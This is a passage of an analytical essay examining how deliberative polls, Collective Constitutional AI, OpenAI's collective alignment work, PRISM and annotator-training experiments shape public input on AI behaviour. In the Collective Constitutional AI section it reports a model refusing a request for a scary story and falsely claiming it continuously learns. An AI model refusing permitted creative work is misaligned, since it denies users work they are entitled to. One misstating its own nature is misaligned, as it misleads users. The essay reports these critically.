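Participants also answered five factual questions whose answers were in the briefing material. They improved most on what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (make things up). The share of correct answers rose from 39.5% to 60.0% in Germany and from 34.0% to 49.6% in the United States. But after the weekend, only 24.4% of American participants and 21.2% of Spanish participants knew what kind of data language models learn from.

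Many participants therefore gave their final opinions without learning some of the basics. They may have learned other things that mattered more to them, such as what happens to a user's chat history. But the low scores make it harder to argue that participants changed their answers mainly because they now understood the technology.

The clearest change was that fewer people said they didn't know. In Germany, the share who agreed that chatbots meant for information should give consistent and predictable answers rose 11.8 points, from 63.2% before deliberation to 75.0% after. The share who disagreed fell by only 0.7 points, while the share who didn't know fell by 11.4, from 14.1% to 2.7%. Fewer Germans also said they didn't know whether informed users should be allowed to treat chatbots however they like, including as romantic partners. Support for that proposal rose from 25.7% to 37.2%, while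 opposition stayed at about 50%.

These are totals, so some people may have switched sides while others switched in the opposite direction. Still, the simplest explanation is that the forum converted few opponents and gave undecided people an opinion. Those who had been undecided are the most likely to have constructed a preference during the session, and another briefing could have changed their new answers most easily.

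### Subtracting the change in the control group

People's answers can change between two surveys for many reasons, including the news, second thoughts and carelessness. To remove these influences, researchers use difference in differences, which is the change among the people who were taught minus the change in the control group. If T₁ and T₂ are the participants' average ratings before and after, and C₁ and C₂ are the control group's, then:

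difference in differences = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service, even if the users don't know. Participants rated it from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). In Brazil, their average fell from 5.08 to 4.02, while the control group's rose from 5.75 to 5.85. Chang and colleagues calculate a difference in differences of −1.148, the largest in the forum.

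In the United States, participants' support for the same proposal fell by 0.97. Support in the control group also fell, by 0.37, so only about 0.60 of the participants' drop counts as an effect of the forum.

Subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change can also produce a shift that participants never made. German participants became slightly less willing to let people use a chatbot's help in a relationship without telling the other person; their average fell by 0.12. The average for the control group, who stayed at home, fell by 0.57. The difference of +0.45 is statistically significant and looks like a move towards secrecy, even though both groups moved away from it.

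The +0.45 figure is correct only if, without the forum, the participants would have changed by as much as the control group did. Nobody can check this assumption directly. The two groups don't need to start with the same opinions, but whatever else was happening must have affected them equally.

### Thirty significant shifts out of 144

Chang and colleagues report a difference in differences for 36 questions in each of the four countries, or 144 tests in all. Thirty are significant at the 5% level: 7 in Brazil, 8 in Germany, 11 in Spain and 4 in the United States. If the forum had changed nothing, chance alone would produce about seven (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). Ten are also significant at the 1% level, where chance would produce one or two. The comparison is rough, because the same people answered all the questions and an unusual sample could produce several false positives together, but the forum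 almost certainly changed some answers.

The control group provides another estimate of how much opinions change without teaching. Its answers changed on 13 of the 144 by the same 5% standard.

The table shows the seven largest shifts and the largest American one. The figures are rounded, so some rows don't add up exactly.

| Country | Proposal | Participants | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
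| Brazil | Use past conversations even if the user isn't informed | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | Take information mainly from the user's national organisations | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.01 |
| Spain | Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 |
| Spain | Use past conversations if the user is informed | +0.49 | −0.40 | +0.90 |
| Brazil | Let people use a chatbot's help in a relationship in secret | −0.45 | +0.28 | −0.73 |
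| Germany | Make chatbots for information consistent and predictable | +0.41 | −0.30 | +0.71 |
| Spain | Make chatbots as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | +0.90 | +0.20 | +0.70 |
| United States | Use past conversations even if the user isn't informed | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

The results on using past conversations are the most convincing. Compared with the control group, support for using them without telling the user fell in all four countries, and support for using them if users are informed and can delete their history rose in all four. Both changes were significant in every country except Germany. If the forum had no effect, a given proposal would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of showing a significant change at the 5% level in at least three countries. These were the only two of the 36 proposals that reached this threshold, and both changes favor informing users.

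These shifts also changed which side was ahead. Before the forum, 43.7% of American participants were in favour of using past conversations without telling the user and 35.7% were against. Afterwards, 34.0% were in favour and 51.8% were against. In Spain, too, more participants were in favour before the forum and more were against afterwards. A company that based its rule on these answers could have chosen the opposite rule if it had surveyed the same people a few weeks earlier.

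Five of the seven significant shifts among Brazilians were towards more protection for users, including less support for offensive answers and more for standard answers that don't rely on personal data. Germans became a little more accepting of romantic chatbots, though on average they still opposed them. In Spain and the United States, people came to want fewer reminders that a chatbot isn't human. The share of Americans who wanted a reminder with every response fell from 33.6% to 19%, and most of the rest preferred occasional reminders or a single one at registration.

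These results don't look rigged by Meta. A company that sells personalised services would presumably like to use people's conversations freely, but the forum made participants less willing to allow it. The results also differed between countries that had the same agenda. Compared with their control groups, Brazilians became less keen on chatbots that draw on the views of international organisations, while Spaniards became keener. These opposite shifts suggest that the briefing didn't simply steer everyone towards the same answer. They don't show that it was neutral, because one briefing can push two audiences in opposite directions, as Kahan and colleagues found with nanotechnology.

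Most answers didn't detectably move. In 122 of the 144 comparisons, the shift was half a point or less. The forum may still have affected these answers, because shifts of less than about 0.4 or 0.5 points usually go undetected in samples of this size. Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged answers are also considered judgements, since people kept them after hearing the arguments against them. That is reasonable for someone who paid attention, but an unchanged average could also come from people who never engaged with the question.

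### Who came to the forum

The polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and assigned the other 1,502 to the control group. Chang and colleagues don't say whether the assignment was random. Even if it was, the groups could have become different afterwards, because people dropped out at different rates. Only 38.9% of the people invited took part, which meant giving up a weekend, compared with 73.8% of the control group, who only had to fill in another survey.

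Suppose that, regardless of the forum, people who follow AI news became 0.6 points more favourable to a proposal that month, while other people's views stayed the same. If followers of AI news made up half of the participants but a third of the control group, the participants' average would rise by 0.3 and the control group's by 0.2. The difference in differences would be 0.1, even if the forum had taught nobody anything. An error of this size could matter for the smaller shifts, but this difference in group makeup could hardly explain a drop of 1.148. Even if every participant followed AI news and nobody in the control group did, the changes in the two groups' average views would have had to differ by more than a point for reasons unrelated to the forum.

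The organisers could have dealt with most of this problem by giving the second survey to everyone they had invited, including the roughly 2,400 who didn't attend. If the assignment was random, comparing everyone invited with everyone not invited would be fair regardless of who attended. But only attendees and the control group got the second survey.

YouGov weighted the results by age, gender and education, and Chang and colleagues conclude that the findings apply to each country's general population. But the weights couldn't correct for interest in AI. About 60% of the participants had already used a chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, so the forum probably attracted people who were unusually curious about AI.

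The German results are the least secure. Before the forum, German participants and their control group differed significantly on 13 of the 36 questions, compared with three in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. Chance would produce about two per country. Five of Germany's eight significant shifts were on those 13 questions, and all five were toward closing the original gap.

A gap like this can close without any teaching. When two groups differ partly by chance, that part of the difference tends to disappear the next time they answer, an effect called regression to the mean. German participants' ratings of taking information from national organisations started 0.70 points below the control group's and finished 0.31 above them. More than half of this 1.009-point shift came from a drop in the control group's ratings. Regression to the mean can't explain the whole shift, since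 the participants overtook the control group, but the forum's real effect may have been much smaller than the full shift.

Regression to the mean is less likely to explain the Brazilian result. Brazilian participants started out 0.67 points less favourable than their control group to the secret use of past conversations. Regression to the mean should have narrowed that gap, but by the end it had grown to 1.83 points.

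### Everyone had the same briefing

Even a perfect control group would not answer the most important question, which is how much the designers influenced the results. Difference in differences compares a session with no session, but measuring designer influence requires comparing this session with one that another competent designer would have prepared. Suppose another team's weekend had lowered Brazilian support for using past conversations by 0.9 points. Designer influence would then account for only about 0.2 points of the drop, because almost any good session would have had a similar effect. If the other team's weekend had instead raised support by 0.3 points, designer influence would be more than 1.4 points. The forum's figures are equally consistent with both cases, because every participant had the same briefing. Distinguishing between them would require a rival briefing, a remedy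 discussed later.

The choice of proposals is another reason for caution. Chang and colleagues conclude that participants cared about transparency and consent, but 15 of the 36 questions mention whether somebody is informed, knows or has given permission. Several proposals also come in pairs that differ mainly on this point, such as making chatbots humanlike "even if the user is not informed" and doing so "if the user is informed". Anyone who reads such a pair will notice the difference. If as many questions had mentioned price or jobs, participants might have seemed to care most about those.

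Participants and the control group answered the same questions, so the questions alone can't explain why participants moved more. But participants also spent a weekend discussing proposals divided in this way. They may have discovered that consent mattered to them, or learned that the organisers wanted to discuss it.

### Norway gave the control group another subject

A smaller poll in Norway had a better control group. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) measured opinions on three government uses of AI: deciding where refugees should live, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to release on parole. Some of the 207 participants discussed AI while the others discussed carbon capture and storage, according to Arnesen's policy brief *Enhancing public sector AI*.

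The people in the control group therefore also gave up a day, read a briefing, talked to strangers and questioned experts. If attending such an event makes people more agreeable or more trusting of the government, it should have affected both groups. The remaining difference between them is the effect of spending the day on AI. Participants also had some control over what the experts talked about, because each discussion group voted on which two questions to submit and a moderator put the most popular ones to the experts.

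The people who discussed AI became more supportive of all three uses. According to the paper's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), their support rose by 0.85 to 1.00 points compared with the control group, on a scale from 1 to 7. That is 14% to 17% of the scale's length, compared with about 11% for the largest shift in Meta's forum. On parole, the average among the 118 people in the AI group rose from 3.58, slightly against, to 4.49, slightly in favour. The average among the 89 people in the control group stayed at about 3.5.

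The day increased both the AI group's support and how much they said they knew about AI, but the experiment doesn't show that the knowledge caused the support. People rated their own knowledge, and someone who has spent five hours on a subject will naturally feel better informed. The day could also have raised support in other ways, for example if the experts seemed sensible and trustworthy enough to handle the technology. A more direct test would be to check whether the people who learned the most also changed their minds the most.

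Surveys of the wider public show a similar pattern. fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, a page from the research project behind the poll, reports that Norwegians' knowledge of AI and support for it have both grown over the years. Public administrators say they know more about AI than ordinary citizens do, and they are more supportive of using it to resettle refugees, but their jobs could explain both differences.

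The researchers drew 24,001 names at random from the population register, but fewer than 1% of those people took part. Of the participants, 61% had higher education, compared with 37% of everyone drawn. Less educated Norwegians might therefore have reacted differently to the same day. The education gap doesn't undermine the comparison between the two groups, which were similar except that the AI group said beforehand that they knew slightly more about AI.

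*Deliberation and AI Optimism*, a conference abstract by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, sets out to compare demographic groups in the data from Meta's 2023 forum. It says earlier research has shown that deliberative polling can increase optimism about AI. The Norwegian poll is better evidence of that effect than the rise in positive views at Meta's forum, because it has a control group for the relevant questions. But it covers only three uses of AI and one briefing, and it took place in 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

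### Two polls from late 2025

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has since run deliberative polls on questions closer to current policy. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one held in October 2025 on Colorado's law about AI systems that help make decisions about people. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal duties of companies that build or use these systems. The national sample had 202 participants and a control group of 273, and a separate Colorado sample had 52 participants and a control group of 67.

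The Colorado sample is too small to detect most of the effects seen so far. In the American part of Meta's forum, which had 393 participants, a shift had to be about half a point to be statistically significant. If people's answers vary as much in Colorado, a shift there would have to be a little over one point, and the largest American shift at Meta's forum was 0.6 points. Finding no significant change among Coloradans would therefore be weak evidence that the session hadn't influenced them.

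Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal worked with the lab on the November 2025 forum on AI agents in the United States and India. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants supported agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the medical and financial tasks if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking about it instead of guessing from their location or language.

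Meta's summary of these answers gives no percentages and no comparison with a control group, so it is unclear whether participants arrived with these views or formed them during the forum. Someone who hears about approval buttons in a briefing may find that they remove a real worry. Or she may accept a risky use only because the briefing presented the button as the solution and left out how often people approve things they haven't read.

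Outside organisations checked the briefing material, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that also advised the forum. According to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, some of the reviewers later sat on the expert panels. Reviewers who know the subject make good panellists, but having approved the briefing, they are unlikely to tell participants that it left something out.

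The organisers also have hopes for the forums. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026), which Siu co-wrote, predicts that they will help society move towards "AI-enabled collaboration rather than resistance or fear". Siu has announced another forum for 2026, with more companies. This doesn't suggest that the organisers slant their briefings on purpose, and the participants in 2023 did become more protective of their data. But people who learn more about AI agents could reasonably become more afraid of them, and organisers who hope for the opposite may be less likely to notice when a briefing understates a good reason for fear.

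## What happens when people are asked without being taught

A designer who worries about slanting a briefing could leave it out and let participants answer from what they already know. Two exercises described earlier came close to this. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected rules for a chatbot from Americans in 2023. In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, people ranked chatbot responses. Neither exercise included an expert panel or a group discussion. But some people didn't know enough to answer well, and both teams had to deal with this when they chose participants and examples, and when they handled the answers afterwards.

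### A screen instead of a lesson

In pilots, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried several ways of teaching participants about generative AI, but the data were still poor. Huang and colleagues therefore added two screening questions, one about which topics people had discussed with friends or family in the last month and one about which they had read news articles about in the last four months. Only people who selected generative AI both times could take part.

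Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of a product takes much less interest than reading about it and then discussing it, so the screen probably excluded a large part of the public. The sample matched American adults on age, gender, income and region, but it represented only those who already took an interest in AI. People who had never thought about chatbots had no say in the rules, although they may well have to deal with one when they contact their bank. Meta's forum also ended up with unusually curious people because turnout was uneven, but here the designers selected for curiosity.

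The people who passed the screen had already learned about AI from journalists and friends, and nobody had checked that material for balance. They had probably learned something from science fiction too, since one of the rules they approved closely follows the first of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. They also learned a little from the instructions, which described what the chatbot could do, including help with scientific research, and said that it would be widely used.

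### Twenty-one examples

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. In pilots without examples, participants were often confused and proposed out-of-scope rules, so the designers wrote 21 statements to start the process. Seven drew directly on Anthropic's constitution. The designers aimed for variety in the rest, and made some deliberately controversial, such as one that put the needs of marginalised communities first.

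Huang and colleagues argue that these examples probably made little difference. After moderation, 275 statements remained, and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the examples.

Comparing the examples with the finished constitution gives this argument some support. At least nine of the 21 examples were included, alone or merged with similar statements. That success rate is unremarkable, since nearly half of all the statements passed. But five of the nine came from Anthropic's constitution, and the nine account for about one in eight of the public's 75 principles. Both constitutions include, word for word, the instruction to choose the response that is "least threatening or aggressive". Another of the public's principles opposes torture, slavery and cruelty, which few people would think of unprompted when asked about a chatbot.

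Counting the examples that survived also misses an indirect influence. The earliest participants read the examples before writing anything, and later participants read what the earlier ones had written. The examples could therefore have influenced the tone and subject of statements by people who never saw them, an effect similar to anchoring.

The designers could test the argument by randomly assigning people to separate Polis conversations, some starting with these 21 examples and others with 21 written by another team, and comparing the resulting constitutions. They would need several conversations for each set, because people react to one another's statements and even two conversations with the same examples would produce somewhat different rules.

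### How votes became rules

Participants submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, and reworded some of the rest. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the chatbot had no way to do so. If participants had first learned what the chatbot could do, the person who wrote that statement might have proposed something usable, such as warning users when they are about to break the law. Instead, the moderators applied that knowledge themselves, and the participant had no chance to respond.

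To choose among the 275 remaining statements, the team used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into groups that tended to vote alike. It found two, one almost twice as large as the other. A statement's score is the share of group A that agrees with it multiplied by the share of group B that agrees:

GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 90% of one group and 50% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If nobody in one group agrees, the score is 0, however popular the statement is in the other. Multiplying the rates prevents the larger group from outvoting the smaller one.

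Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 separate ideas, so the team worked down the public's list until it had 95 too, which put the effective cut-off at 0.723. They matched the number so that they could train both models in the same way and compare them fairly. At this cut-off, a statement that 85% of each group supports is left out of training (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225), but it is included if support in one group rises to 86% (0.86 × 0.85 = 0.731).

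The 38,252 votes come to about 140 per statement. If everyone voted at the same rate, about 50 of those came from the smaller group, so each vote in that group was worth two points, and one point is less than one person's vote. Which 50 people happened to see a statement could easily move its support by five points. Chance hardly matters for statements near the top or bottom of the list, which ran from 0.96 to 0.04, but it probably decided some of the cases near the cut-off.

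The choice of formula can also change which answer wins. Konya and colleagues scored each answer by its support in the group that liked it least. In the earlier example, answer B, supported by 65% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans, therefore beat answer A, supported by 85% and 50%. If the two percentages are multiplied instead, A wins by 0.425 to 0.403.

A "pass" lowers a statement's score as much as a "disagree" does, so statements that people don't understand tend to fail. Vague statements can do well. Under the public's constitution, for example, the model should choose the response with "the most good qualities", and also the "most acceptable" and "most worthwhile" ones. Two opposing statements, one putting the common good first and the other individual liberty, both failed. Huang and colleagues see the generally low disagreement as a sign of common ground. Some of it probably is, but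 people also agree easily with statements that don't require them to give anything up.

### How the public's rules changed a model

The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by the public and one by Anthropic. The two documents shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more of its principles encouraged good behaviour than discouraged bad behaviour.

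The models were almost equally capable, scoring 72.3% and 72.4% on a test of general knowledge and 85.6% and 85.2% on school maths. Raters found them about equally helpful but judged the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model falls back on stereotypes. People who had not been taught about AI first could therefore write rules that worked about as well as a developer's, and better on social bias.

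But some rules had effects that participants may not have wanted. One principle favours the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused, while the other model wrote one. People who voted for that principle may have wanted an AI that doesn't frighten anyone, without wanting it to refuse requests for scary stories.

Another principle favours responses that show the AI learning from its mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model replied that it was continuously learning and became smarter as it saw more data. The other model explained that it didn't learn from new experiences. A short lesson on how developers train models might have led participants to word this principle differently, for example by asking the AI to admit its mistakes.

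These are single responses to prompts that the researchers wrote to bring out differences, so they don't show how often such problems occur. They do support Huang and colleagues' recommendation to show participants examples of how a model behaves, so that they can connect a principle with its results. They also support the recommendation to include more teaching when participants have little experience of generative AI.

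### Ranking responses instead of writing rules

OpenAI's 2025 exercise avoided some of this difficulty because participants ranked four responses to a prompt and didn't have to predict what a principle would do. But this gave the designers more control over which subjects came up. According to Hitzig and colleagues, the prompts were developed from 12 principles in the February 2025 edition of the Model Spec, such as expressing uncertainty and being empathetic. Someone mainly concerned about advertising in chatbots, or the effect of AI on jobs, would have had little opportunity to say so.

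OpenAI compared people's rankings with the Spec by having one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the document. On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was especially high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

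The Spec accounts for only part of the 80%. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5 had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document, so the model might agree with people fairly often without the Spec. Having the same model rank the responses with no document, or with another company's, would show how much the Spec adds.

Agreement also depends on which responses people compare. OpenAI's researchers had a model write responses that represented different opinions about the ideal answer. Suppose a user asks whether people should stop eating beef, and three responses each argue for one view while a fourth sets out the main considerations. Most people will probably rank the fourth first, and so will a model told to be objective. They might agree much less about four balanced responses that each left out something different.

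Researchers then had to work out which rules explained the rankings. In one method, a model looked for patterns of disagreement with the Spec, proposed changes and tested whether they brought its ranking closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked those changes against participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Both methods depend on interpretation by a model or a researcher.

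According to LLMBase's news summary *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified, among other changes, that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants also substantially supported political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI kept its restrictions because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants supported erotica for consenting adults too, but OpenAI postponed a decision on it.

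OpenAI explains that participants judged each case in isolation, so they might, for example, have ranked responses containing erotica without considering children's safety. The company's reviewers considered such risks afterwards, along with the possibility of mass manipulation. In a familiarization session, participants would have heard these arguments before answering and could have accepted or rejected them. Only OpenAI's staff weighed them here, and they may have decided correctly, but nobody knows whether the participants would have agreed after hearing the arguments.

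OpenAI acknowledges that its prompts shaped the feedback and says that better methods would give people more context and "more time for deliberation". In a narrower 2026 follow-up, Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria that participants had rated to score new responses to 140 of the prompts. Then 685 of the original participants and 297 new people ranked those responses. The higher-scoring response won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores also matched the crowd's average ordering in about 75% of comparisons. The criteria therefore captured something that other people wanted too, but the follow-up didn't test whether a lesson or a discussion would change the rankings.

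In March 2026 OpenAI said it was investing in collective alignment, but it reported no new round of public input. It reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026, so the 80% from 2025 can't be taken as agreement with the current document.

### What comes to mind first

The PRISM survey, whose ratings Ghafouri and colleagues checked for consistency, shows more directly what people say without being taught. In late 2023, 1,500 participants described in two to five sentences how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of answers, and no other value was requested in more than 23%. These percentages are approximate because two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately.

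Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the answers as "top of mind". The typical participant spent 13 minutes on the whole survey of about 20 questions. Recent news about chatbots inventing facts may have been one reason so many people thought of truthfulness.

A value that people left out may still have mattered to them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports how participants in the same survey rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Safety averaged about 80, yet only 21% of the written answers asked the AI to protect people from danger. Creativity averaged about 70, but only 9% of the answers asked for it. Only 2% asked for privacy, although the use of people's past conversations produced some of the largest changes of opinion at Meta's forum. A developer who read only the written answers could easily conclude that few people cared about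 privacy.

The question also gave people some of their ideas. It invited them to say whether an AI should behave differently in different situations, such as professional assistance and storytelling. Many of those who wanted such differences mentioned professional settings or storytelling.

People who used the same word didn't always want the same thing. Some who asked for truth wanted the AI to rely on experts, some wanted it to present every side, and a few wanted it to state unpopular facts. These requests would lead to different answers to a question about a vaccine. In a longer session, an organiser could have asked people what they meant, but a developer who has only a sentence has to choose a meaning for them.

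### What stated priorities predict

After the survey, the PRISM participants talked to chatbots. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant rated each response from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues used 29,347 of these ratings to test whether people gave higher ratings to responses with the qualities they had said were important.

The answer depended on how the researchers measured those qualities. They first used features of the text, such as a varied vocabulary for creativity and phrases of caution for safety. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority did not detectably favor text with the matching feature more than other people did. But most of these features were poor measures of what people perceived. Chen and colleagues then measured the qualities using other participants' opinions of each model. People who gave creativity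 a high priority tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative, and the same was true on average across the seven qualities. The effect was small, at about one point on the 100-point scale for a typical difference in priorities and in models.

Of the text features, length had the strongest influence on ratings, though it wasn't on the list of priorities. Among responses to the same message, a typical increase in length went with a rating about 5.6 points higher. People's specific complaints were more informative about how they rated length than their general priorities were. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones. They hadn't been taught anything about AI in between, but had learned what annoyed them by using a chatbot.

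Knowing a person's stated priorities did little to help predict which response that person would prefer. A model that treated everyone alike ordered pairs of responses correctly 65.8% of the time, and adding people's priorities didn't detectably improve on this. Personal information of any kind raised accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people prefer in general raised it by 1.11. Most people had only about six conversations, so a longer record might have helped more. The data were also limited to short responses from 2023 chatbots.

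None of this shows that people's stated priorities were wrong. Chen and colleagues found that people also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. Someone who wants accurate advice about a medicine but can't check the claims may choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough. If that answer contains a mistake, she has favored something she said she didn't want. A developer who has both her stated priority and her rating must then decide which to train on.

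## What happened when annotators were trained to judge in a set way

A developer who finds people's ratings hard to interpret can also teach them how to rate. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with a driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They gave every participant the same goal and checked that they understood it, so only the way participants turned the goal into preferences could change.

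### One goal and two rules

Participants drove a delivery van around a grid and tried to score as many points as possible. In a simple version of the game, they lost 1 point per move, earned 1 for each coin, and earned 50 for reaching the destination, which ended the game. The full version also had obstacles, including sheep. Hitting a sheep lost them 50 points and ended the game. After learning to play, participants compared pairs of short paths, usually three moves long. An algorithm then used their choices to work out how many points everything in the game was worth.

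To do this, the algorithm needs a rule for how people choose. The most common one is that people prefer the path with the higher score so far. Another is that they prefer the path with less regret, which is how far a path falls short of the best decisions:

regret = best total possible from the start − (score so far + most the van can still earn)

Suppose the van starts five moves from the destination and there are no coins on the way. The best possible total is 50 − 5 = 45. Path A goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin on the last one. Path B goes three moves straight towards the destination.

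| | Score so far | Most the van can still earn | Best final total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | −3 + 1 = −2 | 50 − 8 = 42 | 40 | 5 |
| Path B | −3 | 50 − 2 = 48 | 45 | 0 |

Path A is better by one point under the score rule, and path B is better by five under the regret rule. If we convert these gaps to probabilities as in a reward model, the score rule predicts that 73% of people will choose A, while the regret rule predicts that over 99% will choose B.

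An algorithm that uses the wrong rule can learn the wrong goal. Suppose most people choose B because it heads for the destination. Both paths are three moves long and only A has a coin, so an algorithm that uses the score rule could conclude that people dislike coins.

Some of the same researchers had found in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that the regret rule describes people's choices better. But the score rule simplifies the calculations, and much existing research relies on it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tried to get people to choose in a way that fits the algorithm.

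### Three ways to steer a choice

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each path's score while choosing, 43 saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use these numbers. A second round of data collection added 25, 22 and 8 people respectively. A developer couldn't show people these numbers in practice, because anyone who can display the scores already knows the goal the algorithm is supposed to learn.

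In the second experiment, the researchers taught people a rule, with ten people in each group. The score group practised calculating the score of three paths and judged six pairs without guidance. The researchers then told them to go by the score so far, showed them a worked example, and had them judge six more pairs, telling them whether they were right. After that, they explained how not to choose, such as by picking a path because the van might score more later, and gave the group another six pairs with feedback. The regret group had a similar lesson on the "biggest possible final score". The researchers set the pay at $15 an hour, which suggests that the study took about half an hour with a lesson and a quarter of an hour without one.

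The third experiment changed only the question, with nine people in each group. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to encourage the score rule. A third group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to encourage the regret rule.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added two follow-ups when they revised the paper in 2026. In one, people learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged paths in a spaceship game that used different points. The table shows how often people's choices matched each rule in the control group and among people the researchers had steered towards that rule.

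| What the researchers did | People per group | Matched the score rule | Matched the regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the numbers | 39 to 43, plus the second round | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Taught the rule | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Taught the rule, then changed the game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

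Showing people the numbers and teaching them the rule both worked in the original game. Changing the question had a smaller effect, and only for the score rule. The control groups already followed the regret rule fairly often, so there was less room to push people towards it.

I would treat the exact percentages with caution. In the teaching experiment, each group's roughly 500 choices came from only ten people, so one unusual person would account for a tenth of a group's data. The significance tests nevertheless treat every choice as a separate observation.

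The people who had learned a rule also got a different question. The score group was asked "which path has the highest score so far?", which has a correct answer and isn't about preferences. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the question. The lesson may have changed how people judge, or it may have helped them follow an instruction.

Participants' later answers suggest that some were following instructions. The researchers asked how often they had agreed with the rule they were taught, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for the regret rule but 4.2 for the score rule. Yet the two groups made choices that matched their rules equally often, so a developer who looked only at the choices couldn't tell that one group had more doubts.

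### When the lesson didn't carry over

The score rule carried over to the spaceship game, but the regret rule didn't. This may be because regret is hard to calculate in an unfamiliar game, since it depends on the best route from wherever the path ends. The regret group rated their ability to work out the quantity they had been taught at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 in the score group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offer a less simple explanation. They suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. The regret group did find it harder to focus, but they rated the difficulty at only 2.4 on average, on a scale from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult").

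In the other follow-up, the van could enter a tunnel and come out of another one at random. The researchers tried the decision-making question again, and also "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They meant the second question to encourage a third rule, which accounts for how lucky the van was in the tunnel. Neither question had a significant effect in the intended direction, but the second significantly shifted choices towards the regret rule. So even designers who know that wording matters may not be able to predict which way it will shift people's choices.

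### A better match can still teach the wrong goal

The researchers then tested whether the choices helped the algorithm learn the real goal. The algorithm worked out the points from people's choices, and the researchers found the best way to drive according to those points and scored that driving in the real game. On a scale where 0 is as good as random driving and 1 is perfect, they counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. They repeated this with many smaller sets of choices and compared how often each group's choices led to near-optimal driving.

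Showing people the numbers usually helped under both rules, and so did changing the question in the original game. Teaching the regret rule also helped. But teaching the score rule gave worse results than no teaching, even though people's choices matched the rule much more often.

This is probably because the score rule needs particular kinds of pairs. If both paths have three moves, the algorithm can't learn from the comparison whether moving loses or earns points. For example, if every move earned 1 point instead of losing 1, both scores would rise by 6 and the same path would still be ahead. But the best strategy would now be to drive around forever without reaching the destination. To rule this out, the algorithm needs pairs where one path reaches the destination early. When the researchers added 50 artificial pairs of this kind, the algorithm more often learned to drive well.

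The spaceship game had the opposite result. Learning the regret rule didn't make people's choices match it any better, but the algorithm still learned better from those choices than from the control group's. So a developer can't assume that training annotators until they follow a rule will produce a better model, or that a model has improved because they followed it.

### Public values have no points table

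Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider their method a way to improve data quality. They say they try to change only how people express what they want, not what they want. This is a reasonable defence in the game because the researchers set the goal themselves. They could therefore exclude people who had misunderstood it, including 33 of the 60 in the question experiment, and compare what the algorithm learned with the real points.

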